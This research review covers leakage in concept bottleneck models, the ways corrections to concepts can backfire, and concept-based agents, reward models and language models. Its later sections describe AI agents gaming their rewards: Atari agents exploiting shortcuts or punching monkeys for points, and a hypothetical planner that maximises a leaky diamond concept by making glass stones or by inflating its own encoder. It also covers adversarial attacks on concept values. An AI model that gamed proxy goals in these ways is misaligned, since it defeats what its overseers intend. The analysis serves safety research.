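| Tree with extra branches | The groups are large enough to test for leakage | Birds, 45 concepts: 47.4%, against 55.6% for a soft tree | Leakage in the marked branches |

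## What happens when a person corrects a leaky concept?

Suppose a photograph shows a bird with black wings, so the true concept value is 1, but the concept encoder outputs 0. The model also has a side channel that has learned to carry a 1 whenever the encoder makes this mistake. The label predictor adds the two numbers and outputs 1, which is correct. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, the side channel still carries its 1, so the label predictor outputs 2, which is wrong.

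The person's correction was accurate, but it failed because training had fitted the label predictor to both the encoder's mistake and the signal that compensated for it, and the correction removed only the mistake. The compensating signal doesn't need a side channel, since a leaky model can also carry it in the values of other concepts. An agent could have the same problem if its planner relied on some other signal to make up for errors in c_diamond. Setting c_diamond to the true amount of diamond could then make its plans worse.

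### The original hope

In 2020, the main attraction of the design was that a person could intervene to correct the model's concepts. On the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues found that correcting just two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Most of the correct values came from a single radiologist, and similar networks already matched the consensus grade about as well as individual radiologists did. The researchers therefore thought a radiologist working with the model might do better than either alone, though they said only careful studies with people could show this.

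Corrections also improved accuracy on birds, but a large gain required correcting several groups of attributes. One reason is that the researchers chose the groups at random, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird in question. They called these results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same attributes.

In the same experiments, the effect of corrections varied with how the model was trained. The independent knee model was slightly less accurate than the others without corrections, but the most accurate once all ten concepts were corrected. Its label predictor was trained on true concept values, which are what an intervention supplies. A joint knee model with λ = 0.01, which put little weight on the concept labels, became slightly less accurate when given the true values.

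Replacing the three-layer label predictor with a linear one made corrections less effective, for no obvious reason. The models were about equally accurate before any corrections, so Koh and colleagues concluded that concept accuracy and label accuracy are not enough to predict how a model will respond to corrections.

### The case for some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model can leak and still respond well to corrections. The representation of each concept $j$ consists of the part that an intervention changes, $\bar C_j$, and a remainder, $R_j$. In a model with a side channel, $\bar C_j$ is the concept's own number and $R_j$ is the side channel, which all the concepts share. Leakage is benign if it meets two conditions.

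The first is sufficiency:

$$I(Y;R\mid C)\approx I(Y;X\mid C)$$

R stands for all the remainders together. The right side is the information that the named concepts lack and the remainders must supply.

The second is localisation:

$$I(\bar C_j;Y\mid R_j,\hat C_{-j})\approx I(C_j;Y\mid C_{-j})$$

The subscript −j means every concept except j. The right side is what the true label of concept j adds once the other concepts are known. The left side is what the changeable part adds once everything else in the bottleneck is known. If the side channel contained a second copy of "black wings", the changeable part would add nothing, and the label predictor could ignore a correction to that part.

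These quantities are hard to optimise directly, so Espinosa Zarlenga proposes an extra training loss:

$$L_{\text{int}}=\mathbb E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x\mid C:=c)),\,y\big)\big]$$

This is the label loss when every concept is set to its true value and the remainders still come from the image. In the opening example, the output of 2 would increase this loss, so training would discourage the side channel from compensating for the encoder. As the weight on this loss grows, the label predictor's training approaches independent training.

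Under standard assumptions, minimising this loss achieves sufficiency. The argument for localisation relies on the hypothesis that neural networks tend to find simpler solutions. If the true value of a concept is always available in one place, storing it again somewhere else makes the solution more complicated.

One experiment supports the hypothesis. Espinosa Zarlenga trained an ordinary bird classifier without a concept loss, but overwrote 22 of its neurons with true concept values when computing $L_{\text{int}}$. Correcting those neurons later improved the classifier's accuracy. The neurons' own outputs also predicted the matching concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, although no loss had directly trained them to.

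The main evidence comes from the bird model with 22 concepts and a 500-number side channel, which Espinosa Zarlenga trained with the new loss. It was almost 26 points more accurate than a strict independent model, and its concepts were about as accurate as the strict model's, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. Correcting the concepts improved its predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that each label predictor gave to each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same in both models. Two strict models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.5, while a model with a side channel and no $L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

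This comparison leaves out most of the side channel. Hundreds of smaller weights can have a large combined effect, and the side channel accounts for the gain in accuracy. Although the two models give similar weights to the named concepts, one of them also depends heavily on information that has no named concept.

Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the named concepts explain only part of such a model's reasoning, but replies that no model can give a full explanation when its concepts are incomplete. That reply confuses explaining why a bird belongs to its species, which incomplete concepts cannot fully do, with explaining why a model made its prediction. Incomplete concepts can still fully explain a strict model's prediction, because it depends only on the concept values.

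### What the two conditions do not guarantee

Espinosa Zarlenga acknowledged that no property of the representation alone can ensure a good response to corrections, because the response also depends on the label predictor. Later in 2026, Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, showed how badly corrections can go wrong in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They define intervention harm as the average label loss after a correction minus the average label loss before it, so a positive value means that accurate corrections made the predictions worse.

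This harm can provably be arbitrarily large, even when a model meets the localisation condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the sufficiency condition.

The proof uses one named concept, C, and one unnamed factor, U, both fair coin flips. The label is Y = C + bU, where b > 1. The encoder gets C wrong with probability p. The side channel stores 0 if U equals the encoder's output and 1 if it differs, and the label predictor works out U from this value and the encoder's output.

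Take b = 3, and suppose that C is 1, U is 0 and the encoder wrongly outputs 0. The true label is 1.

| | Concept value | Side channel | U as worked out | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 0 | 0 ("same") | 0 | 0 |
| After correction | 1 | 0 ("same") | 1 | 4 |

The correction changed the prediction from 1 too low to 3 too high. The side channel's "same" referred to the encoder's original output, but the label predictor now applies it to the corrected value.

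Over all cases, the mean squared error rises from p to b²p. If p is 0.01 and b is 100, it rises from 0.01 to 100, although the side channel falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits.

However, the harm can be arbitrarily large only because b can be, and a large b also spreads out the labels. Their variance is (1 + b²)/4, so the harm is always less than 4p times the variance, or 4% of the variance when p is 0.01. In this construction, corrections make the mistakes bigger but not more frequent, since the share of wrong predictions is p both before and after the correction. The theorem shows that the two conditions do not make corrections safe, but it leaves open how much harm occurs in trained models.

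### Correcting only some of the concepts

The loss $L_{\text{int}}$ would penalise the code in the proof, because it tests the model with the concept corrected. But it tests the model only with every concept corrected, and few people would check 50 or 100 attributes of a bird. Suppose the label loss is 0.50 before any correction, then 0.55, 0.52 and 0.20 as a person corrects three concepts in turn. $L_{\text{int}}$ depends only on the 0.20, so it does not discourage the rise to 0.55 after the first correction.

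Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse:

$$L_{\text{mono}}=\mathbb E\big[\max(0,\ \ell_{S\cup\{i\}}-\ell_S)\big]$$

Here S is a set of concepts that already have their true values, i is one more concept to correct, and ℓ is the label loss for one example. In the case above, the first correction adds 0.05 to the penalty and the other two add nothing. With 50 concepts there are about 10¹⁵ possible sets, so training uses a small sample of them at a time. The penalty adjusts the side channel and the label predictor but not the concept values, because otherwise the encoder could reduce the penalty by making its concepts less accurate.

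In experiments on artificial data with five named concepts, the researchers tested all 120 orders of correcting them. Without $L_{\text{int}}$ or the monotonic loss, 84% of the orders did harm at some point. Training with $L_{\text{int}}$ made a full correction beneficial, but some partial corrections still did harm. Adding the monotonic loss reduced the largest partial harm by up to 99.7%. The monotonic loss alone was less effective than $L_{\text{int}}$ at preventing harm from a full correction, so the two losses work best together. Harm was also more common when the unnamed concepts mattered more to the label.

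The CUB experiments used models with side channels, trained on 80 different sets of 50 attributes, and tested 512 random orders of correction. Without $L_{\text{int}}$ or the monotonic loss, correcting all 50 attributes raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With $L_{\text{int}}$, it lowered the label loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2% of the orders the label loss at some point rose above its value before any correction. The monotonic loss cut this share to 51.4%. It also cut the largest harm from partial correction, averaged over the models, from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

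Corrections therefore did harm very often in the models trained with $L_{\text{int}}$ alone, but the harm was small. But the figures are averages over many photographs, so a correction that is harmless on average can still make the prediction wrong for a particular bird.

Label accuracy stayed at about 78% with every combination of losses, but $L_{\text{int}}$ made the concept values somewhat less accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.141 without it, 0.156 with it, and 0.146 with both losses.

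Verghese and colleagues suggest that partial corrections do harm because they create combinations of values that were not in the label predictor's training data. The side channel may still reflect the old concept value, or a person may correct the wing colour and leave a related attribute unchanged. The second problem can occur even when the concept set is complete. The researchers note that they sampled corrections at random, whereas a person would choose which concepts to check.

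### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Corrections should be most useful when an image is poor. A radiologist may recognise a bone spur in a noisy X-ray that confuses the encoder. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) found that leaky models often fail to benefit from corrections in this situation.

In one experiment, researchers added random black and white specks to test images and corrected more and more concepts. A bottleneck without a side channel eventually became as accurate on the noisy images as on the clean ones. Each correction replaces a concept value with a constant, such as 1 for "present". Once a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same input whether the image is clean or noisy.

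In a concept embedding model, a corrected concept's vector still depends on the image. If noise in the image distorts the vectors, the distortion remains even after a person corrects every concept. The researchers call this leakage poisoning. In a plot, the vectors from clean and noisy bird images formed separate groups both before and after full correction.

Bounded intervenability is a proposed minimum standard for concept corrections. After a person corrects some concepts, the model should be at least as accurate as the best predictor that uses only those concepts, whatever has happened to the image. This conflicts with using leakage to make up for missing concepts, because the leaked information has to survive a correction, and it can be misleading when the image is unfamiliar.

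Their own design, MixCEM, tries to let the information through only when it is reliable. It learns two fixed vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", which are the same for every image. It then adds a part computed from the image, and reduces that part when the encoder is uncertain:

$$c_j^{\pm}=\bar c_j^{\pm}+\big(1-H(\hat p_j)\big)\,r_j^{\pm}(x)$$

Here $\bar c_j^{\pm}$ are the fixed vectors, $r_j^{\pm}(x)$ are the parts computed from the image, and $H(\hat p_j)$ is the entropy of the concept's predicted probability in bits. The model keeps 92% of the image's contribution at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9, and none at 0.5. Training also rewards accurate label predictions made from the fixed vectors and true concepts alone, and sometimes removes the image's contribution at random.

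MixCEM usually met the minimum standard on noisy images, and was the only design that did so while also making up for missing concepts. Its largest gains were on animal photographs with only nine named concepts, where it was up to about 48% more accurate than a concept embedding model after corrections. It also did better on blurred and low-resolution images. It fell short of the standard on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, which the researchers attribute to unreliable concept labels.

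Without corrections, noise still lowered accuracy sharply. With 22 bird concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels lowered the concept embedding model's accuracy from 74% to 24%, and MixCEM's from 75% to 30%. MixCEM also didn't always regain its full accuracy after corrections. And if an image is so poor that the expert can't identify a concept either, the expert can't correct the model's prediction of that concept.

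The design depends on the encoder being less certain about unfamiliar images. It was less certain about the noisy bird images, but an encoder that is confidently wrong would let nearly all of the misleading information through.

### When people make the corrections

All of these experiments took the corrections from dataset labels. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole et al., 2026) reports two studies of what people do, with 705 participants. One group judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and the other judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each participant classified ten items, of which the model got about eight right.

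The model used six concepts, such as "time pressure" for emails and "striped chest" for birds. The researchers trained its two parts independently and gave it no side channel, so the results mainly concern how people use corrections, not the effects of leakage. These are the shares of items that participants classified correctly:

| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
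| Predicted label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and concepts that participants could change | 83% | 83% |

In both tasks, people were more accurate when shown the concepts than without help, but neither version with concepts was significantly better overall than the predicted label alone. Concepts did help when the model was wrong about an email. Participants who could see the concepts but not change them were then right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the label.

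Participants were more likely to change wrong concept values than correct ones, but they left most wrong values alone. On emails, they changed 22% of wrong values and 9% of correct ones. On sparrows, they changed 33% of wrong values and 5% of correct ones.

These rates may help explain why changing concepts helped only with sparrows. If the model got five of an item's six concepts right, people would spoil about two right values for every wrong one they fixed at the email rates, but would fix more than they spoiled at the sparrow rates. A value counts as wrong here if it differs from the dataset's label, but whether an email conveys time pressure is partly a matter of opinion. Some participants may also have changed values just to see what would happen.

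Participants classified 88% of sparrows correctly when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. On emails, the figures were 82% and 83%. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. With these participants excluded, accuracy on sparrows was 86%, significantly higher than with the label alone. The remaining participants may simply have been more motivated, but Bogani and colleagues point out that the same exclusion made no difference on emails.

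The sparrow task was also unusually favourable to corrections, because the researchers chose photographs in which all six features were visible and checked the concept labels by hand. CUB's usual labels include parts that are hidden in the photograph.

Changing concepts may have made people trust the model less. In both studies, participants were asked whether the model could outperform a novice, and those who had changed concepts gave it lower ratings than those who saw only its label. The two groups' overall trust did not differ significantly. Bogani and colleagues suspect that seeing the model get concepts wrong can lead people to discount its predictions, even correct ones.

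## What has been found in agents, reward models and language models built on named concepts?

In a game-playing agent, an action selector replaces the classifier's label predictor. It uses named facts about the game, such as the distance between the ball and the paddle, to choose a move. Delfosse and colleagues built such agents for nine Atari games and called them SCoBots, short for Successive Concept Bottleneck agents.

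A SCoBot has two bottleneck layers. The first lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour. The second uses fixed functions to compute relations from those objects, such as distance and speed. A small neural network then learns by trial and error to choose moves from these values. The researchers convert this network into a decision tree, so a person can follow each move as a series of comparisons. At one moment in a skiing game, the agent turned right because its horizontal distance to the left flag was above 15 pixels.

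### A Pong player that ignored the ball

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. One successful agent used a decision tree that based its moves mainly on the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the game's program makes the opponent follow the ball, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

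To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. SCoBots and ordinary neural-network agents both fell to about the level of random play. Saliency maps for the ordinary agents had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem.

The researchers corrected the fault by removing the opponent from the list of objects. The new agents could play whether or not the opponent was visible. Removing only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough, because a neural network can recompute that distance from their positions.

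In Pong, the agent based its moves on the wrong concept, although all the concept values were correct. This differs from the fault of an encoder that computes "black tail" from a bird's wings. The concept names helped people notice the agent's fault. They would not have noticed it from the score, which was 17.2 before the correction and 17.5 after it.

The table gives average scores from three training runs. For the guided agents, people removed the concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards.

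| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Ordinary network | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,080 | 5,043 | 2,127 | 210 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 106.6 | 137.4 | 102.2 | 23.1 | 160.7 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
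| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |
| Tennis | 2.4 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −23.8 | −8.3 |

The guided SCoBots beat the ordinary network on seven of the nine games. But they had an advantage, because software read the objects' positions from the game's memory for them, while the ordinary network worked from the pixels. The ordinary network was also much stronger on an older version of the games, where it scored 13,297 on Kangaroo.

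Delfosse and colleagues did not measure leakage, and their set-up could hardly have produced any, because the concept values were nearly exact readings from memory and no encoder had learned to put other information into them. They imitated an imperfect encoder by hiding 5% of the objects and adding random errors of about three pixels to the positions. Agents that still used the neural network to choose actions learned about as well as before on every game except Kangaroo. Unlike these random errors, however, a leaky encoder's errors can contain useful information.

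### Rewards written over named quantities

The same named values can also define what an agent is rewarded for. Delfosse and colleagues added a reward that is a weighted sum of relations:

$$R=\sum_g \alpha_g\,g$$

Here g is the value of a relation, such as a distance, and the weight α_g sets how strongly the agent is rewarded or penalised for it.

The game Skiing rewards passing between pairs of flags only at the end of a run, so an agent has trouble learning which moves earned the reward. The researchers first added a reward based on the skier's horizontal distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. The distances were accurate, but the reward did not match the researchers' goal of having the skier pass between the flags and continue. Adding a reward for speed solved the problem and brought the agent 83% of the way from random play to the human score.

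In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue a young kangaroo, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. Agents without guidance learned to punch monkeys. The guided agents, which got an extra reward for moving towards the young kangaroo, completed the level in every evaluation. The code for this reward encourages running left on some floors, right on others, and always upwards, so much of the solution came from a person who knew the route.

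Rewarding an agent based on a named quantity can also keep it from learning a shortcut. When the researchers rewarded a Pong agent for keeping its paddle level with the ball, it learned to play without relying on the opponent's position. With the extra reward, a beginning agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230.

### Learning concepts while acting

In most environments, software cannot read the concepts directly from memory, so people or machines have to label them. An agent may pass through millions of situations during training, so Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, tried to reduce the number of labels it needs.

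The method alternates between two stages. In the first, the current agent plays, and the method collects screens far enough apart in time not to be near-copies. Several concept encoders predict the concepts in each screen, and an annotator labels the screens on which the encoders disagree most. In the second stage, the main encoder stays fixed while the action selector learns from reward. The improved agent then plays again to supply new screens.

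Each label in the table covers all the concepts in a single screen. The comparison method, by Zabounidis and colleagues (2023), receives labels continuously. The last two columns give the results when GPT-4o, a model that accepts images, did the labelling.

| Environment | Labels with LICORICE | Labels with the comparison method | GPT-4o's labelling error | Share of best reward with GPT-4o's labels |
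|---|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCartPole | 500 | 4 million | 0.24 (squared error) | under 25% |
| DoorKey | 300 | 4 million | 30% | 83% |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 1 million | 13% | 88% |
| Boxing | 3,000 | 15 million | 82% | under 25% |
| Pong | 5,000 | 10 million | 87% | under 25% |

With accurate labels, both methods reached nearly 100% of the reward that an agent earns when it receives the true concepts. These labels came from the games' own code or memory, so the experiment does not include the mistakes people would make in labeling.

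The repeated rounds of labelling mattered most in PixelCartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. When Ye and colleagues used all their labels in a single round, the agent earned 53% of the best reward, and its squared concept error was 0.08 instead of 0.02. An unskilled agent never reaches many of the situations that a skilled one does, so the encoder had not learned to identify the concepts in them. For c_diamond, this suggests developers would have to keep labelling new situations as the agent improved.

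The DoorKey result also shows that a good reward is weak evidence that an agent's concepts are accurate. The agent trained on GPT-4o's labels got 31% of its concept values wrong but still earned 83% of the best reward. Some of those concepts may have mattered little to the task.

Ye and colleagues also tested interventions. They randomly changed about a fifth of the concept values in three environments and added noise in a fourth, which lowered the reward. Restoring the true values one concept at a time raised it again. This is good evidence that the agent uses its concepts. But they added the errors after training, so the action selector had no chance to learn a signal that compensated for them.

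Their main results cover reward, concept error and interventions, but not leakage. Keeping the encoder fixed while the action selector learns removes the direct incentive to leak, but sequentially trained classifiers still leaked. The comparison method trains both parts together, using the reinforcement learning loss instead of the label loss, so it has the same incentive to leak as a jointly trained classifier.

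### Reward models built from named attributes

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers then train the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. An ordinary reward model outputs a single score without showing what it is based on. The reward model in *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) instead computes the score from ten named attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, safety and readability.

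For a prompt x and a response y, the reward is

$$r(x,y)=\sum_k w_k(x)\,c_k(x,y)$$

The value c_k is the response's score on attribute k, and the weight w_k is how much that attribute matters for this prompt. If one response has reward r and another has r′, the model predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability σ(r − r′).

In an invented example with two attributes, response A scores 2 for correctness and 0 for readability, while response B scores 1 and 2. For a question about a drug dose, the weights might be 0.7 for correctness and 0.3 for readability. A then gets 1.4 and B gets 1.3, so the model predicts a 52% chance that a person prefers A. For a bedtime story, the weights might be reversed, so A gets 0.6, B gets 1.7, and the model predicts a 75% chance that a person prefers B.

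Laguna and colleagues wanted to learn these attributes from few labels, each recording which of two responses is better on one attribute. Their best method requests the labels it expects to reduce the model's uncertainty most. Attribute accuracy rose faster than with randomly chosen labels, but accuracy on overall preferences was about the same. As with classifiers, the accuracy of the final prediction was therefore a poor measure of whether the named values were right.

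In this experiment, GPT-4o rather than people compared the responses on each attribute, and the researchers computed the overall preference as a weighted sum of its answers. The ten attributes therefore determine the preference by construction, much as the voted attributes determine the species in CUB, so the results cannot show how much of a real person's preference the ten attributes leave out.

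Laguna and colleagues warn that bottlenecks can leak, but they did not measure leakage in their model. They trained the attributes and the preference together, weighting the two losses equally, and passed the attributes on as continuous values. Studies have repeatedly found leakage in classifiers trained this way.

The paper does report a related problem, which it also calls information leakage. Llama-3-8B turned the text into numbers that already correlated strongly with the attributes, and extra attribute labels hardly helped. Llama-3-8B had probably been trained on the same dataset. The main experiment used an older model, released before the dataset.

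ArmoRM, from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024), is a larger model of the same kind. It starts with a language model that other researchers had trained to predict overall preferences. A new linear layer on top of this frozen model predicts 19 attribute ratings, and another network weights them according to the prompt. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

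ArmoRM's attribute scores are harder to interpret because they are all linear functions of features that had been trained to predict preference. A score for "honesty" could easily include general appeal unrelated to honesty. Laguna and colleagues raise a similar concern and also criticise the lack of any evaluation of the individual attributes.

*reward-lens* (2026) examines where in the network ArmoRM's preferences form. For pairs of responses that differ in a quality such as correctness, it finds the layer at which the difference in reward first reaches half its final size. In an ordinary reward model, this layer was about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it was earlier on average and varied much more from pair to pair. This method locates preferences but does not test whether an attribute score contains only the attribute it is named after.

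### Helpfulness or length?

These attributes could easily track length by mistake. If longer responses tend to get higher helpfulness ratings, a model can predict helpfulness partly by estimating length. A language model trained on the predicted score could then raise it by writing more.

ArmoRM's developers found that most of its attribute scores correlated strongly with verbosity. They corrected each score by subtracting a multiple of the verbosity score:

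$$r_i'=r_i-\lambda_i\,r_{\text{verbosity}}$$

Each λ_i was chosen so that the corrected score had no correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the tendency for longer responses to score higher, but the score can still depend on length without being correlated with it. For example, it could be highest for medium-length responses and equally low for very short and very long ones. The correction may also remove legitimate credit for length, since some questions need a long answer.

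Laguna and colleagues made verbosity one of their ten attributes but did not test whether the other nine also track length. Labelling length separately may not keep it out of the other attributes, since a complete concept set did not stop leakage in Mahinpei and colleagues' three-number task. A simple test would be to pad responses with harmless repetition and see whether their correctness scores change.

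### Language models with a concept layer

*Concept Bottleneck Language Models For protein design* (2024) describes language models that fill in missing parts of protein sequences and have a layer in which each neuron stands for a named concept. A linear map connects the concept values to the predicted parts. The largest model has 3 billion parameters, and its predictions were about as good as those of ordinary protein models. Changing a concept value to get a protein with a particular property changed that property three times as much as other methods did. The models evidently use their concept neurons, but a neuron that controls its named property can still carry other information.

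*Concept Layers* (2025) adds named concepts to an existing language model instead of training a new one. At any layer the developer chooses, it projects the model's internal values onto concept directions, and people can then edit the projected values. Good performance after the projection would be little evidence that the names are accurate, as with the bottlenecks that developers add to trained image networks.

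The company Guide Labs has trained the largest general-purpose example. Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, describe how its concept module works. An ordinary language model computes an internal vector h for each token, which is a word or part of a word, and predicts the text from h. The concept module replaces h with a sum of concept vectors:

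$$\bar h=\sum_i k_iK_i+\sum_j u_jU_j$$

Each named concept i has a learned vector K_i and an activation k_i between 0 and 1. The second sum works the same way for unnamed concepts that the model forms by itself. Because the output layer is linear, each concept's effect on the score of a possible next token can be calculated exactly. If a concept would add 2.0 to a token's score at an activation of 1, it adds 1.8 at an activation of 0.9. Setting the activation to 0 removes that 1.8.

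The labels for named concepts, such as "legal" or "apology", apply to whole chunks of text rather than to single tokens. If p_t is the activation at token t, the training loss compares the label with

$$P=1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$$

If a chunk of three tokens has activations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8, in any order, P is 0.91. The concept loss therefore does not determine which token should have the highest value, and the model could use the order to carry information unrelated to the concept.

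Another loss trains the unnamed sum to match what remains of h after subtracting the vectors of the named concepts that are truly present. If the model meets this target and gets the named concepts right, the two sums add up to h, and the output layer receives everything it would have received without the module. The design sorts information into named and unnamed parts but does not limit the total, which may explain why models with and without the module had almost the same benchmark accuracy at every size Ismail and colleagues tested.

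A further loss penalises correlation between the named and unnamed concepts. This discourages the model from storing the same information in both, but it does not ensure that the information is stored in the right place. For example, if the activation for "legal" already encodes a text's tone, the penalty discourages the unnamed concepts from encoding tone as well.

Ismail and colleagues report that larger models detected the named concepts just as well as smaller models did, and kept the concept module more independent of the remaining information. A classifier could also identify concepts better from the module than from the remaining information, but none of these tests measures leakage.

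### How much of the prediction is named?

In February 2026, Guide Labs released *Steerling-8B*, a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. It has about 33,000 named concepts, about 100,000 unnamed ones discovered during training, and a side channel for information the concepts don't capture. On held-out text, more than 84% of the contribution to each token's score came from the concepts, and removing the side channel had only a small effect on several benchmarks.

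The 84% covers the named and the discovered concepts together. Guide Labs' announcement gives no separate figure for the named ones, so the share of the prediction that passes through human-named concepts could be much smaller. Even a high share would not rule out leakage, because a Llama model of the same size represents each token with 4,096 numbers, and 33,000 concept activations are more than enough to encode them, whatever the concepts are called.

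The company also reports that the model detects its named concepts with an AUC of 0.962. The announcement does not include a leakage measurement, and a high AUC does not show whether information leaks through the concepts.

On the forum LessWrong, *simulus shortform* describes Steerling-8B as basically a model that passes its final internal values through a sparse autoencoder, with an extra loss that aligns the activations with labelled concepts. If so, someone still has to work out what the discovered concepts mean after training. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* compares them with the named concepts. On a measure of coherence, the named concepts mostly scored between 0.35 and 0.45 and the discovered ones between 0.20 and 0.30, with considerable overlap. A language model also rated each concept's clarity and usefulness from the tokens most strongly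 associated with it. Because they rely on those tokens, the ratings cannot detect information carried by differences among a concept's weaker activations.

Guide Labs presents editing concepts as a way to control the model, and shows examples in which turning off an unwanted concept removed it from the generated text. But other concepts or the side channel may still carry the unwanted information, as with corrections to a leaky classifier.

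## Would a goal attached to a named concept stay attached?

Delfosse and colleagues defined rewards for their Atari agents using named quantities read from the games' memory, so errors in a learned encoder could not affect the rewards. In the proposal U(c_diamond), an encoder supplies the value of c_diamond and a planner searches for ways to raise it. Predictions about how that combination would behave rest partly on experiments with classifiers and partly on reasoning about planners.

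The goal could become detached from its concept in four ways. The concept's value might carry extra information that the planner can exploit, or it might be wrong on the unusual inputs that a search finds. It might track what people would say about diamonds instead of the diamonds themselves. Or it might lose its meaning when the agent's world model changes.

### Glass stones that score a little

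Suppose an agent can spend a day making either ten diamonds or 120 glass stones. The encoder gives each diamond a value of 0.90 and each glass stone 0.08. Rounded to 0 or 1, all 130 values are correct, so concept accuracy as usually measured is 100%. But the agent's utility is the sum of the unrounded values, which is 9.0 for the diamonds and 9.6 for the glass stones, so the agent makes the glass stones.

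The agent will make glass stones instead of diamonds whenever it can make more than 0.90/0.08 = 11.25 glass stones with the resources needed for one diamond. If a training penalty cut the glass value to 0.001, the threshold would rise to 900, which the agent may still be able to exceed.

A classifier's output of 0.08 might not be a mistake. If 8% of the training stones that looked like this were diamonds, 0.08 is the right probability for a stone of unknown origin, and anyone who wanted diamonds would be right to take 120 such stones over ten near-certain ones. But the agent made its stones out of glass, so none of them are diamonds, and the probability that was correct for stones people collected is wrong for these.

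A threshold at 0.5 removes this error, because ten diamonds now count as 10 and the glass as 0. But the agent then has a reason to make anything that crosses the threshold. If some cut or coating raises a glass stone to 0.51, that stone counts as much as a diamond, and 120 of them count twelve times as much as ten diamonds.

Experiments have shown that learned concept values carry extra information of this kind, even when every rounded value is correct. Whether an agent would exploit this information is an inference that depends on how easy it is to do so. If diamonds score slightly higher in bright light, an agent might install lamps and go on making diamonds. The leak does serious damage only if raising the value in some other way is easier than making diamonds.

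### Taking the pressure off the goal variable

The evidence from classifiers may overstate how much c_diamond would leak. A classifier's label predictor receives only the concept values, so joint training rewards the encoder for putting into them any information that helps predict the label. A planner can use the agent's whole world model to predict what will happen, and needs c_diamond only to score the outcome. The world model acts as a very large side channel, so also recording the weather in c_diamond would not improve any prediction.

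This holds only if developers train the encoder on concept labels alone and then freeze it. If training for higher utility could also change the encoder, the easiest way to raise utility would be to make the encoder give everything a high value. Jointly trained classifiers don't have this problem, because their label loss penalises errors in both directions.

The digit experiments of Mahinpei and colleagues showed that even a frozen encoder can leak information. A side channel removes one reason for leakage, but it does not make a concept's value depend only on that concept.

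Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions for benign leakage don't guarantee that a goal attached to a concept will stay attached. Suppose a display case may contain a diamond and, independently, glass. The value of c_diamond is 1 if there is a diamond and 0 otherwise, plus 0.08 if there is glass. The side channel records the glass, and the label depends only on the diamond. Anyone who knows the side channel can subtract the 0.08 and recover the truth about the diamond, so the model meets both conditions exactly. But a planner that maximises c_diamond gains by adding glass, because it maximises the value without that correction. Localising the leakage may be enough for a person who wants to correct a concept, but a concept used as a goal must have a value free of leakage.

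### Searching for a high score

An accuracy test averages over examples people collected, whereas a planner looks for the highest value it can find. Suppose an encoder gives a very high value to one in a million of the outcomes that contain no diamond. A test on 10,000 examples has about a 1% chance of including such an outcome. A planner that compares ten million varied plans will find about ten that lead to one, and it may well choose one of those plans.

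Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to cause an error, gives some idea of how often a search succeeds. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) made imperceptible changes to images to change the concept values while leaving the predicted label the same. Their erasure attack was meant to make the model miss concepts it had detected. For knee images, where concepts are graded, they counted any change above a set size as a success. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded.

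| Training | Digits | Birds | Knees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Robust, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Robust, two-stage | 18% | 23% | 1% |

When an attack on the joint models did not target the concepts, it erased at most 4% of them, so these errors are rare unless something searches for them.

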